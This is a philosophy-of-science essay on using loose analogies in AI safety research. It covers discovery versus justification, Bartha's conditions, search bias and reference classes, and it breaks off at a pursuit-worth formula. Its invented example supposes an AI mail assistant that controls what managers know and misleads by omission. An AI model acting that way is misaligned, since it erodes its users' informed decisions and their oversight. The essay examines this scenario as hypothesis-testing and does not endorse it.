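# Loose analogies in AI safety research: generating hypotheses and supporting them

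## Generating a hypothesis, pursuing it and supporting it

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of what worries them has not happened yet, so they look for ideas in comparable cases from royal courts, armies, firms, and sometimes plays and novels. In these analogies, the familiar case is the source and the AI system is the target. Many of the analogies are loose, meaning that nobody has first shown that the source and target share the causes that matter. People usually defend a loose analogy by saying that it does no harm if it only suggests a problem to examine and nobody counts it as evidence that the problem is real. This defence relies on a distinction between generating a hypothesis and supporting it, which philosophers of science drew in the 1930s and have debated ever since.

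In an invented example, a researcher is reading about regents, the officials who governed on behalf of child emperors. One regent never openly disobeyed his emperor, but he decided which petitions reached the palace and who got an audience. Within a few years, the boy was signing decrees about a country he knew only through his regent. The researcher's employer has just given its managers an AI assistant that reads two hundred messages a day and writes a one-page summary. She wonders whether such an assistant could come to control what a manager knows.

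So far the analogy has only suggested a hypothesis. Stated more carefully, the hypothesis is that managers who rely on the summary stop thinking about whatever the assistant leaves out, and that their decisions come to reflect what it includes.

The same analogy might also give her a reason to pursue the hypothesis, meaning to spend time and money developing or testing it without yet accepting it. Histories of regencies describe how regents kept control by getting rid of rival advisers and cutting off other access to the monarch. She can start designing a study by checking for counterparts in an office, for example whether managers stop opening the inbox and whether anyone still tells them things in person.

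Or she might use the regents as support. Regents who controlled the flow of information tended to end up ruling, she argues, and the assistant controls the flow of information, so it will probably end up ruling too. Now the history is a premise, and she owes her readers a good deal more. She needs to know how many regents had the same control and handed over power on time. She also needs some reason to think that whatever drove the ambitious ones has a counterpart in a piece of software, or else that the motive makes no difference. (How much support an analogy can give when someone does this work is a matter of degree.)

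Finally, suppose she runs the study, finds that managers do lose track of things, and opens her paper with the boy emperor so that readers see the point faster. She is then using the analogy as an illustration. A rough way to tell support from the other three uses is to delete the analogy from the paper and ask whether the reader has less reason to believe the conclusion. If so, the analogy was serving as evidence, even if the author called it something else.

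People mix these uses up even in fields with much longer experience of analogy. Nyrup, in a doctoral thesis on how scientists generate and choose hypotheses, examines a long dispute among archaeologists over whether analogies are legitimate. The archaeologists were using analogies to think of interpretations, to decide which ones deserved work, and to argue that an interpretation was right, but many of them argued as if analogy posed a single problem. Nyrup argues that each use has its own standards and its own ways of going wrong.

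### Discovery and justification

The German philosopher Reichenbach (1938) gave the classic statement of the distinction between the context of discovery and the context of justification in *Experience and Prediction*. He illustrated it with the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how he presents it in public. Reichenbach observed that real thinking, in scientists as much as in anyone else, is vague and jumpy and skips steps that a full argument would need. He concluded that a theory of knowledge could not be both logically complete and faithful to what goes on in people's heads. He left the study of actual thinking to psychologists and proposed that philosophers study a "rational reconstruction", a tidied version of the reasoning with the missing steps filled in.

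Karl Popper had made a similar distinction four years earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes a passage in which he wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone, "whether it is a musical theme, a dramatic conflict, or a scientific theory", may interest psychologists but has no bearing on the logical analysis of knowledge. That analysis starts once the idea exists, and covers whether it can be tested and what it contradicts. Reichenbach thought observed facts could make a theory probable, while Popper denied this and held that a theory can at best survive attempts to refute it. But neither would have judged a theory more or less credible because it had a strange origin.

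The stock example is Friedrich Kekulé, the German chemist who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, groups him with Poincaré and Archimedes, who also had their breakthroughs while their minds wandered, and asks whether the origin of such an idea is relevant to accepting it. For benzene the origin seems irrelevant, because chemists could test the structure by counting the distinct compounds that form when other atoms replace benzene's hydrogens and comparing the count with what a ring allows. Nauta (1977), in *Context of discovery en context of justification*, gives the more extreme case of the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who irritated his colleagues by telling them that a goddess inspired his theorems. They could not use that answer, but they could check a theorem regardless of who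 inspired it.

These stories are a biased sample. People remember Kekulé's snake because benzene really is a ring, and chemists who dreamed of something else and wasted a year on it do not get into the textbooks. His story is therefore good evidence that a true idea can have a silly origin, but it is no evidence of how often silly origins yield true ideas.

### What the critics left standing

The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson objected that Reichenbach's followers had dismissed something rational. He argued that there are reasons for suggesting a hypothesis as well as for accepting it, and that the reasons for suggesting it follow a pattern, which philosophers call abduction. Someone observes a surprising phenomenon that would not be surprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, so there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type.

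The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two objections to Hanson's pattern. Any surprising fact has many possible explanations, so the pattern allows too many hypotheses. The hypothesis also already appears in the premises, so the pattern doesn't explain how anyone thinks of it. Larry Laudan, another American philosopher of science, put the second objection bluntly in *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?*, where he said that Hanson had championed discovery with a method for evaluating hypotheses. Still, Hanson was right that people can have better and worse reasons for raising a possibility before anyone tests it. The regent case does rather badly by his standard, because his pattern begins with an anomaly and the researcher has none. She has a product that reminds her of a story about a palace, but no manager has behaved oddly.

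Thomas Kuhn criticised the distinction between discovery and justification more broadly. *The good old discovery-justification distinction* (García and Ilcic, 2025) reproduces a 1962 passage in which he reported that such distinctions became "extraordinarily problematic" when he tried to apply them to how scientists actually gain and accept knowledge. He concluded that they belonged to a theory of knowledge, which history could test like any other theory. One of his examples was oxygen, which Scheele and Priestley each isolated. Priestley did not recognise it as a new gas, and Lavoisier, who built a new account of combustion on it in 1777, thought it was a compound containing a "principle of acidity", so nobody can identify a moment when discovery ended and justification began. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, who had studied under Reichenbach, later recalled being so shocked by Kuhn's dismissal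 of the distinction that he stopped reading the book.

If Kuhn is right about the history, an analogy continues to influence research after it has suggested a hypothesis. The researcher will revise her hypothesis as she tests it, and the analogy with regents may still affect what she looks for months later. For instance, she may keep checking whether the assistant shuts out rival advisers and never think to check whether it simply summarises badly.

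How much of this applies to Reichenbach depends on what he meant, and his readers disagree. Laudan, in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, reads him as using the contexts of discovery and justification to separate everything that bears on a theory's truth from everything else in the episode, and never as stages in time. García and Ilcic take him to assume that the phases of discovery and justification can be told apart. Nyrup finds that his view shifted. On Nyrup's account, the contexts in a 1935 note are two activities, working something out and defending it in public, but by 1938 the context of justification has become an ideal that even published papers only approximate.

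The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene counted seven distinctions that people had conflated under one name. Aufrecht's list of them includes an order in time, a split between empirical and logical considerations, and a division of labour between historians and philosophers. Hoyningen-Huene thought they all share a minimal core, the difference between describing how a claim arose and evaluating it. Thomas Sturm and Gerd Gigerenzer restated that core as two questions about any claim p: how did someone come to accept p, and is p justified?

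Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, replies that this was not Reichenbach's own distinction. Reichenbach's rational reconstruction has to keep any logical errors the scientist made, so it remains largely a description. The reasoning is judged afterwards, in what he called the critical task of epistemology. Aufrecht's reading is persuasive, but it concerns where the distinction came from. If the distinction holds, an idea's origin is no reason to reject it, and Aufrecht does not think her reading is a reason to give the distinction up.

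The version that survives is the pair of questions, and it is weaker than many people who invoke it suppose. Two questions can differ while the answer to one still helps answer the other. Hoyningen-Huene leaves open whether a hypothesis's history ever matters to evaluating it, but sometimes it plainly does. Suppose an engineer compares a thousand summaries with the original messages and, as a result, suspects that the mail assistant drops bad news. Explaining how she came by the idea also gives the evidence for it. The reader of court histories may hold the same hypothesis, but explaining how she came by it gives no such evidence.

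### Pursuit

Dividing research into discovery and justification leaves no obvious place for the decision to spend six months on an idea. Laudan supplied one in 1977, in answer to a charge, which he associated with Kuhn among others, that scientists are irrational because they often work on theories with less support than the competition, or on several incompatible theories at once. He replied that accepting a theory and pursuing it are different acts with different standards. He proposed that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems overall, and pursue the one that is currently solving new problems fastest. A young theory can be the fastest even if it has solved far fewer problems in total. Around the same time, Ernan McMullin distinguished a theory's credibility from its promise for future research, and noted that a well-established theory may have little promise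 left.

Probability theory shows why the standards for pursuing a hypothesis differ from those for supporting it. If a hypothesis H entails a weaker claim c, then c is true whenever H is, so P(H) ≤ P(c). Let H be "the assistant leaves messages out, and this changes what the manager decides", and let c be "the assistant leaves messages out". The weaker claim is at least as probable, but it is uninteresting because any summary leaves things out. Someone who worked only on the most probable claims would never get to H. Laudan uses an argument of this form to show that scope and generality, which scientists rightly want in a theory, cannot be signs that the theory is true.

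Many philosophers don't accept pursuit as a separate stage. They keep only the contexts of discovery and justification, and count early appraisal as a weak kind of justification that marks a hypothesis as promising but not confirmed. Reichenbach held that even before any test, nobody could seriously maintain a theory unless inductive relations led to it from known facts. He argued that Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery before astronomers confirmed it because the known facts already pointed to it. In his later work, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held instead that putting a hypothesis on the list of things to test "commits us to nothing", and that an improbable hypothesis may deserve an early trial if it is easy to refute.

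Peirce's view seems more convincing. Spending an afternoon checking the mail assistant for a serious fault can be worthwhile even if the fault is unlikely. Nyrup builds on Peirce and weighs what researchers can expect to learn against the resources required. But researchers still need a reason to pursue a hypothesis, and the fact that it occurred to them while reading isn't one.

### The harmlessness claim

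The philosopher Nelson Goodman stated the most permissive view in a passage that Aufrecht uses as an epigraph. He wrote that the scientist may use "divination by inspection of entrails, or any clap-trappery" that he thinks will get results, and that the philosopher must then make sense of what the scientist produces.

The argument that loose analogies are harmless when they only suggest hypotheses starts from the premise that how a person thought of a hypothesis makes no difference to whether it is true. A loose analogy used this way is only part of how the person thought of the hypothesis. The conclusion is that any source of ideas is permissible, including court histories and entrails.

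The opening premise is correct. Whether the assistant comes to control what managers know doesn't depend on whether the researcher got the idea from a regent, a server log or a dream. But the defence needs two further assumptions, usually unstated, to get from this premise about truth to a conclusion about what people may do.

One questionable assumption is that generating hypotheses takes almost no time or effort. Thinking of the regent took the researcher none. But if she acts on the idea, a team spends months on it that it could have spent on the engineer's suspicion about bad news. If she only publishes it, other people have to read it and decide whether to act. The example of Kekulé's snake doesn't settle whether the assumption is true.

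The other assumption is that the separation between suggesting and supporting holds in practice. In Goodman's account, somebody keeps track of which is which. Suppose instead that the researcher mentions the regents in her introduction and clearly marks them as the inspiration for her question. A second author cites her for the "concern" that assistants may come to control their users. A third cites the second for the statement that systems which control information tend to acquire power, with regents as the example. The analogy began as a suggestion and is now used as support, though nobody has added any evidence. Reichenbach and Popper don't rule out this slip, because they were describing how people ought to assess a claim. We have to observe people to find out whether they do keep the two apart.

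## How much support an analogy can give

The slip does harm only if the analogy is weaker evidence than later authors assumed. If regents were good evidence about mail assistants, the third author would be justified in citing them, however the comparison started out. Philosophers' estimates of how much support an analogy can give range from near certainty, for scale models of ships, to none at all. The amount depends surprisingly little on the number of resemblances.

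### Sorting the similarities

In 1966 Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out analogies as tables with one column for the source and one for the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) combines her table with terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the accepted similarities, and the negative analogy of the accepted differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The conclusion someone hopes to draw starts out in this third group. For the regent and the mail assistant, the table might look like this.

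| Regent (source) | Mail assistant (target) | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads petitions before the emperor does | Reads messages before the manager does | Positive |
| Decides which petitions go further | Decides what goes into the summary | Positive |
| Serves a child who cannot leave the palace | Serves an adult who can open her own inbox | Negative |
| Gets rid of rival advisers | May or may not displace other ways of hearing news | Neutral |
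| Wants to stay in power | May or may not have anything like this aim | Neutral |
| Ends up deciding what the emperor signs | May end up deciding what the manager does | Neutral (the conclusion) |

Hesse used the term "horizontal relations" for the similarities and differences across a row. Vertical relations hold within a column, as when control over petitions helps keep a regent in power. A loose analogy usually has many horizontal relations, but nobody has checked whether the vertical relations in one column also hold in the other.

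Counting the rows of the table is a poor way to judge how much support the analogy gives. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance makes the conclusion a little more probable, unless we know it to be irrelevant. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows why that exception matters. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the features, since the first two rows could easily be one row or five.

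Hesse therefore required more than resemblance. The source and target must share some observable features, those features must be causally related in the source to the one being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that relation. Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. Points attracted the fluid, so he predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points, but he knew they occurred together in the laboratory. He ended by calling for a test, writing "Let the experiment be made".

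### Bartha's conditions, applied to the regent

In his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Paul Bartha starts with the vertical relations. He first requires a prior association, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature. Spelling out that connection shows which features are critical to it. He then requires potential for generalisation, meaning some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. The analogy fails this condition if the target is known to lack a critical feature, which he calls a critical disanalogy.

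For the regent, even the prior association takes some work to identify, because the history fits at least two accounts. On one account, the regent wanted to stay in power, so he kept the boy ignorant and got rid of anyone who might inform him. The critical features are then the regent's ambition and his power to remove rivals. On the other account, the boy couldn't decide about things he had never heard of, so his decrees followed whatever the regent let through. The critical features are then that one person selected the boy's information and that the boy had no other source, and the regent's ambition hardly matters.

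The researcher now has to examine the target of the analogy. If she relies on the account about ambition, the assistant must have something that plays the same role as ambition. Whether it does depends on how engineers built it and how it behaves, which she can't learn from court histories. The analogy would fail if she had good evidence that the assistant has nothing of the kind. If she relies on the account about ignorance, she should check whether managers still read their own mail. A manager who does has the other source of information that the boy lacked, which is a critical disanalogy, but the difference disappears if managers stop reading it. The modest hypothesis, that managers lose track of what the summary omits, has therefore not been ruled out, and she knows what observation would refute it. The claim that the assistant will end up ruling needs much more support.

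Which differences are critical depends on what the analogy is for. Molinari, in *Disanalogies as a failure of De-idealization*, describes Lord Kelvin's 1867 proposal that atoms are vortex rings in the ether, the fluid that physicists then thought filled space. Kelvin had watched smoke rings hold their shape through turbulence. Smoke rings differ from atoms in many ways that didn't bother him, but he wanted to explain why atoms last, so it was critical that his vortices turned out to be unstable.

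Bartha's conditions are easy to meet. In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran points out that one shared critical feature is enough if nobody knows of a critical difference. Ignorance about the target therefore helps an analogy to pass, which should worry anyone who writes about future AI systems. Bartha defends the conditions with the example of someone buying a used car. Suppose she is still considering one car, and a second car shares a feature she cares about and, as far as she knows, doesn't differ in any other such feature. It would be unreasonable for her to rule out the second car. Easwaran rightly finds this mostly convincing, but it only gives her reason to look at the second car, not yet to buy it.

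### Three grades of support

In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha distinguishes three grades of support. Let H be a hypothesis about the target and E a new observation. E strongly confirms H if P(H|E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some high threshold r. E incrementally confirms H if it raises the probability of H by any amount, so that P(H|E) > P(H). The weakest grade is plausibility, which he interprets as a non-negligible prior probability P(H).

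His example of strong confirmation is the work of William Froude, a nineteenth-century English engineer who tested model ships. Froude found that the resistance due to waves and eddies depends on v/√(gl), where v is the ship's speed, l is the length of its hull and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If this number is the same for two ships, their resistances are in the ratio of the cubes of their lengths. To predict this resistance for a 100-metre ship travelling at 10 metres per second, an engineer can tow a 4-metre model at 2 metres per second and multiply the result by 25³, or 15,625. The engineer can trust the answer because a well-tested law already covers both hulls.

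Bartha's example of incremental confirmation is research on spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which motor neurons die. People with the disease have a mutated gene, SMN1, and depend on an imperfect backup gene, SMN2. Mice have only one such gene, and a mouse with two faulty copies dies as an embryo, so no mouse gets the disease naturally. Researchers therefore deleted one copy and modified the other to resemble human SMN2. The resulting mice develop the disease, and work on them has helped produce treatments for people. The researchers made the source (mice) resemble the target (humans) in the respect that mattered, which is impossible when the source is a historical figure.

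Bartha's example of an analogy that gives only plausibility seems stronger than most analogies about AI. The archaeologist Christopher Donnan wanted to explain marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru. He learned that present-day potters in the same region, who have a continuous link to the Moche, mark their pots to tell them apart after sharing a kiln. Donnan still claimed only a "possible explanation" that further data might test. If his analogy gives only plausibility, the regent analogy can hardly give more.

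### Darwin's "very slight degree"

Bartha's formula for plausibility is a probability, although plausibility seems to belong with suggesting a hypothesis rather than supporting it. Charles Darwin combined suggestion and support in a letter of May 1860, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with the known struggle for existence and the variability of living things, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He then asked why he shouldn't try out the hypothesis on a large number of facts. On the usual reading, which some scholars dispute, the analogy gives a little support to the hypothesis and a reason to keep working on it.

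Even a little support from an analogy can make a large difference to a researcher's final conclusion. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose two researchers see the same experiment, with a likelihood ratio of 20. One started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and ends up at about 2%. The other had a vivid analogy in mind and started at 1 in 10, so she ends up at about 69%. Nearly all of the difference between their final probabilities comes from the analogy, even if she sincerely says that it only suggested the idea and that her confidence comes from the experiment.

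There is also a formal reason to doubt that an analogy can do more than help set a prior. Confirmation requires new information, and the facts about regents have been known for centuries. If they are already part of the background knowledge K, adding them as evidence E leaves the probability of the hypothesis H unchanged: P(H|E and K) = P(H|K). The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued further that anyone with a rule for raising her confidence without new evidence can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Wesley Salmon avoided this problem by saying that analogies help show that a new hypothesis is serious enough to get a usable prior.

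### Whether the analogy does any of the work

The philosopher John Norton thinks that the support people attribute to analogy comes from facts. On his material theory of induction, no general rule determines when a property of the source carries over to the target. In *Material Theory Responses*, he writes that whether the setting is hospitable to an inference is a factual matter, and that this fact justifies the inference. Galileo, for example, saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and compared them to mountain peaks that catch the sun at dawn. According to Norton, Galileo was entitled to infer that the moon had mountains because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows in the same way on the earth and the moon.

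On a related view, which Botting (2017) calls eliminativism in *The Cumulative Force of Analogies*, analogies may lead people to good arguments but are never part of them. If every case with feature P also has feature Q, and the target has P, then it follows that the target has Q, without any mention of the source.

Eliminativism is useful as an exercise even for someone who doesn't accept it. The researcher could try to write down the general claim behind her analogy with regents. "Whoever chooses what a decision-maker hears ends up in charge" is false, since spam filters and private secretaries choose what people hear every day and rarely end up in charge. "People who read only a summary decide on the basis of what is in it" is much more believable, but a study of two hundred office workers would support it far better than any number of historical examples involving emperors.

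There are cases in which the source can't be dropped. If make, year, mileage, condition and the like fix the price of a used car, a buyer can infer the price of one car from that of an identical one, but she does need to know the first price. Bartha's main objection to Norton is that his account works only if someone already knows the general fact that covers both cases. Often people propose an analogy because they are still looking for one. Around 1870 the physicist George Stokes suggested that the lines in the spectrum of hydrogen might be like the overtones of a vibrating string, in which case their frequencies should stand in simple whole-number ratios. George Stoney found some that fitted, but only by using the numbers 20, 27 and 32, and many of the lines he should have seen were missing. (With whole numbers as large as 32, it isn't hard to fit a few ratios.)

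This disagreement makes less difference for loose analogies than it might seem, because on either view the researcher still has to find out about managers and mail. Norton would say that the analogy with regents gives no warrant until someone establishes the fact that covers both cases, and Bartha would call the hypothesis plausible at most.

### Analogue experiments

Some philosophers claim that an analogy can confirm a hypothesis about a target that nobody can observe. Their main case is Hawking radiation, which black holes emit in theory but nobody can detect from Earth. Physicists have built laboratory systems described by equations of the same form and looked for a similar effect in them. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) argues that a positive result raises the probability that real black holes radiate. Because the result is new,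 the objection about old evidence doesn't apply.

In their model, X is the statement that the source and target share the relevant structure, A that the model of the source is adequate, and M that the model of the target is adequate. E is the laboratory result. They assume that X is neither certain nor impossible, that X makes both A and M more probable, that A makes E more probable, and that the source and target are connected only through X. It follows that P(M|E) > P(M), because E raises the probability of A, which raises that of X, which raises that of M.

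Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter (2019), in *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, illustrate the model with an antiviral drug that doctors test on rats before giving it to people. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the rat and human immune systems share the structure that matters. If they do, the drug works in people with probability 80%, and otherwise with probability 40%, and the same figures hold for rats. A trial succeeds 90% of the time if the drug works in rats and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Before the trial, the probability that the drug works in people is 60%, and a success raises it to about 66%. The theorem guarantees an increase, but the increase can be very small. If the chance of shared structure is only 2%, the same success raises the probability from 40.8% to 41.4%.

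Bartha objects that the model assumes too much before any result comes in. Suppose someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she puts a coin biased towards heads in each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, she puts a coin biased towards tails in each. She takes one box away, and the coin in the other lands heads when tossed. This is evidence about the coin in the missing box only because she put matching coins in both. Similarly, the assumption that X might be true looks modest, but the model's structure already guarantees that the source and target are correlated, and we have no such guarantee for a royal court and a mail program.

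Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich make a similar objection in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018). They argue that a laboratory result can confirm only the model of the laboratory system, and that using it to confirm a claim about black holes begs the question. Nappo and Cangiotti reply in *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) that these experiments are ordinary analogies of the kind Hesse described, and that a general account of how such analogies confirm hypotheses can answer the objection.

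Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter worry that the model makes confirmation too easy. The Big Bang is a common cause of everything that happened afterwards, so almost any observation would very weakly confirm almost any hypothesis. They also imagine a patient called Jones who must choose between two drugs. One cured 80% of the people who took it. The other cured 95% of rats, and her doctors calculate from this that it should cure 80% of people. They expect almost everyone to choose the drug that doctors have tried on people, even though the two probabilities are equal.

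Even if the defenders are right about black holes, their argument doesn't extend to regents. *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?* (2019) distinguishes analogue simulation from mere analogue illustration, and argues that it is much harder to see how an illustration could confirm anything. In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), Karim Thébault, who helped develop the Bayesian model, treats ordinary arguments by analogy as speculative inferences that cannot provide confirmation. He adds that evidence from highly speculative inferences cannot justify risky actions.

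### What a search is bound to find

The person who presents an analogy chooses the source case and the similarities, and a critic would have chosen different ones. This selection can remove all the support the analogy would otherwise have given.

Suppose 5% of historical episodes superficially match any given story about AI, and the researcher looks through 200 episodes for one that resembles her hypothesis about mail assistants. On average she will find ten matches, and if the episodes are independent, the probability that she finds none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. Both figures are the same whether or not her hypothesis is true.

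The likelihood ratio of "she found a match" is therefore almost exactly 1. Even if a match were certain when her hypothesis is true, the ratio would be only 1/0.99996, or about 1.00004, and a prior probability of 10% would rise to about 10.0003%. Someone else could use the same episode in a paper but have chosen it alone, before knowing how it turned out. If a match then has a probability of 15% when the hypothesis is true and 5% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3, and finding a match raises the probability of the hypothesis from 10% to 25%.

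She could find a match without deliberately searching for one. With these numbers, 14 episodes give her a better than even chance, and anyone who enjoys history remembers more than 14. Similarly, if fifty researchers each think of a few comparisons and only the most striking gets published, readers see the result of a search that no single person carried out.

### Counting all the cases

The remedy is a reference class, the full set of comparable cases, including those that turned out the other way. Suppose she defines her class before looking at outcomes, as all regents who controlled a young ruler's information, and finds 40 of them. Of these, 12 kept power after the ruler came of age and 28 handed it over. Now she has a rate of 30%. With only 40 cases it is a rough one, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 18% to 45%. Still, she has learned something that one memorable regent could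 never have told her, which is that most of them handed over. (Anyone who cites deposed monarchs should likewise count those who died on the throne.)

The 30% is a fact about regents, and several things must be true before it is much evidence about software. The records must be reasonably complete, which is doubtful if chroniclers wrote more about usurpers than about regents who retired on time. Control of information must also have made a difference. If 12 of 40 other regents who lacked such control also kept power, she has learned how often regents keep power, but not whether controlling information helps them do it. And if ambitious regents were more likely both to seize control of information and to keep power, ambition may explain why the two occurred together.

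Most importantly, whatever produced the 30% must also operate in the target. Let t be the probability that it does, and suppose that without the history she would put the chance of the bad outcome at 5%. Her new estimate is t × 30% + (1 − t) × 5%. If t is 20%, the estimate doubles to 10%, but if t is 2%, it rises only to 5.5%. Data on more regents would make the 30% more precise, but to estimate t she has to study the assistant and the people who use it.

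She also has to defend her choice of class, because even a complete and honestly counted class can be the wrong one. A mail assistant resembles a regent in some ways and a private secretary in others, and private secretaries presumably take over from their employers very rarely. If she tries several classes and reports the one with the most alarming rate, she is again searching for an analogy that supports her hypothesis.

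### Why stories are different

A historical episode can prove that something is possible, even if the search for it was biased, because one real case is enough. If one regent took over by controlling petitions, then a regent can do this. Fiction doesn't provide such proof, because its events didn't happen.

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, described how people kept bringing up the *Terminator* films when he tried to discuss advanced AI. He noticed that they treated the plot as "an illustrative historical case", as if it had happened on another planet and might happen again here, though none of them thought the films were prophecies. He caught himself doing the same thing. When someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces, Yudkowsky protested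 that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about someone who had never existed.

A reader sees a scene that an author chose to write, and authors choose scenes that make good stories. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. An author also can't leave details uncertain. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Each detail the author settles makes the whole story less probable. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all being true.

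He does allow that fiction can provide some evidence in one way. If Vinge depicted a technology as weak because he expected it to be weak, the novel is evidence of what Vinge thought. Its value as evidence about the technology then depends on how good a forecaster Vinge was, and on whether he was forecasting at all or just needed his character to be in trouble.

A story can still support an argument even if it never happened. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued about abortion by imagining a violinist who needs to use another person's kidneys to survive. If a reader agrees that the violinist's right to life gives him no claim on the other person's body, and that the same principle covers pregnancy, then to be consistent she must either reach the same conclusion about pregnancy or change her mind about the violinist.

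An invented case can refute a general rule in the same way. Suppose a company proposes that an assistant cannot mislead its user if every sentence it writes is true. A short story about a steward who tells his master only true things, but doesn't mention the fire in the east wing, refutes this rule by showing that someone can coherently mislead without saying anything false. The story isn't evidence of how often this happens, and even its coherence needs checking, because a novelist can leave out a step that would have to be built in a real system.

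## What a cheap hypothesis costs

An analogy can be a good reason to work on a hypothesis even if it doesn't make the hypothesis more probable. Nyrup argues for this in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei*, using a case from physics in which an analogy saved researchers a good deal of work. If Nyrup is right, the researcher who thought of the regent only has to show that the research is worth the effort, not that regents are evidence about mail assistants.

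### The nucleus as a drop of water

In 1928–29 George Gamow, a Russian doctoral student visiting Western Europe, proposed treating the atomic nucleus rather like a small drop of water, with surface tension holding its particles together. He wanted to explain mass defects. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its separate parts, and the missing mass corresponds to the energy that binds them. According to *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, an earlier version of the paper, Gamow's calculated curve had the right general shape but was reasonably accurate only for the lighter elements. He tried to improve it by adding the electrons that physicists then believed were inside the nucleus, ran into a theoretical problem he couldn't solve, and by the summer of 1930 was turning to other work.

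Other physicists continued to develop the model. Ernest Rutherford, who like Niels Bohr had supported Gamow's work, admitted in 1930 that the model was "imperfect and speculative", but valued it as the first attempt to interpret the mass-defect curve. After the neutron was discovered in 1932, Werner Heisenberg and Carl von Weizsäcker revised the model to fit the curve better. Bohr and others used it to explain why stable elements can become radioactive when hit by neutrons. On their account, the neutron excites the drop, and particles then evaporate from it. In 1938–39, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch combined these two lines of work to explain nuclear fission.

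Why was it reasonable to work on Gamow's model in 1930, when it had known faults and physicists could have tried many other equations? Salmon would appeal to the model's prior probability, which he thought analogies help to estimate. Bartha also ties plausibility to prior probability, but adds that calling a hypothesis plausible implies it is worth investigating, provided the investigation is feasible and valuable. On Nyrup's reading, however, the analogy mainly contributes support, and the information about feasibility and value comes from elsewhere.

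Nyrup doubts that physicists in 1930 thought the drop model much more probable than the alternatives. A decision to pursue a hypothesis also depends on the resources the research takes and how much the answer matters, so an analogy may motivate research by changing one of these without making the hypothesis more probable. A higher probability can even make a hypothesis less worth pursuing.

Nyrup thinks the drop analogy was valuable because it let physicists transfer a way of modelling they already understood. Adapting the mathematics of drops was quicker than inventing something from scratch, and if the adapted model gave a correct explanation, they would understand it straight away. Physicists might also pursue an analogy to bring two subjects under one theory, as when they compared a gas to billiard balls and hoped to explain heat by ordinary mechanics. But Bohr and Rutherford don't seem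 to have expected a single theory of water drops and nuclei.

Physicists could use the physics of drops to calculate when a nucleus should split. Surface tension contributes an energy proportional to the drop's surface area. A nucleus has a volume roughly proportional to A, its total number of protons and neutrons, so its radius grows as A^(1/3) and its surface as A^(2/3). The protons repel one another, and in a large enough nucleus the repulsion overcomes the surface tension. In the model this happens when Z²/A reaches about 42.2, where Z is the number of protons. For uranium-238, which has 92 protons, Z²/A is about 35.6. That is close enough to the limit that the nucleus should split fairly easily.

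Norton, who thinks that facts alone support an argument from analogy, describes in *The Material Theory of Induction* how the physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf compared the same model with experiments. The model reproduced the limit for fission well, but it put the energy levels of excited nuclei too far apart. Norton argues that they judged the analogy by measurement, never by weighing similarities against differences. His view is compatible with Nyrup's account, which explains why anyone thought the model worth testing.

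The regent analogy has much less to transfer. Nobody has equations for regents, and the researcher gets only a few things to look for, such as whether managers stop opening the inbox. She would do better with an analogy to auditors, who can't read every invoice and therefore have sampling methods with known error rates. If she draws 300 omitted messages at random and finds that none of them mattered, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the omitted messages matter. (Auditors are less fun to read about than regents.)

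### The expected value of finding out

Nyrup expresses the decision as a formula for the expected utility of pursuing a hypothesis H:

EU(p(H)) = P(H) × Σ [U(Aᵢ, H) × P(Aᵢ | p(H), H)]
 + P(¬H) × Σ [U(Aᵢ, ¬H) × P(Aᵢ | p(H), ¬H)]
 − C(p(H))

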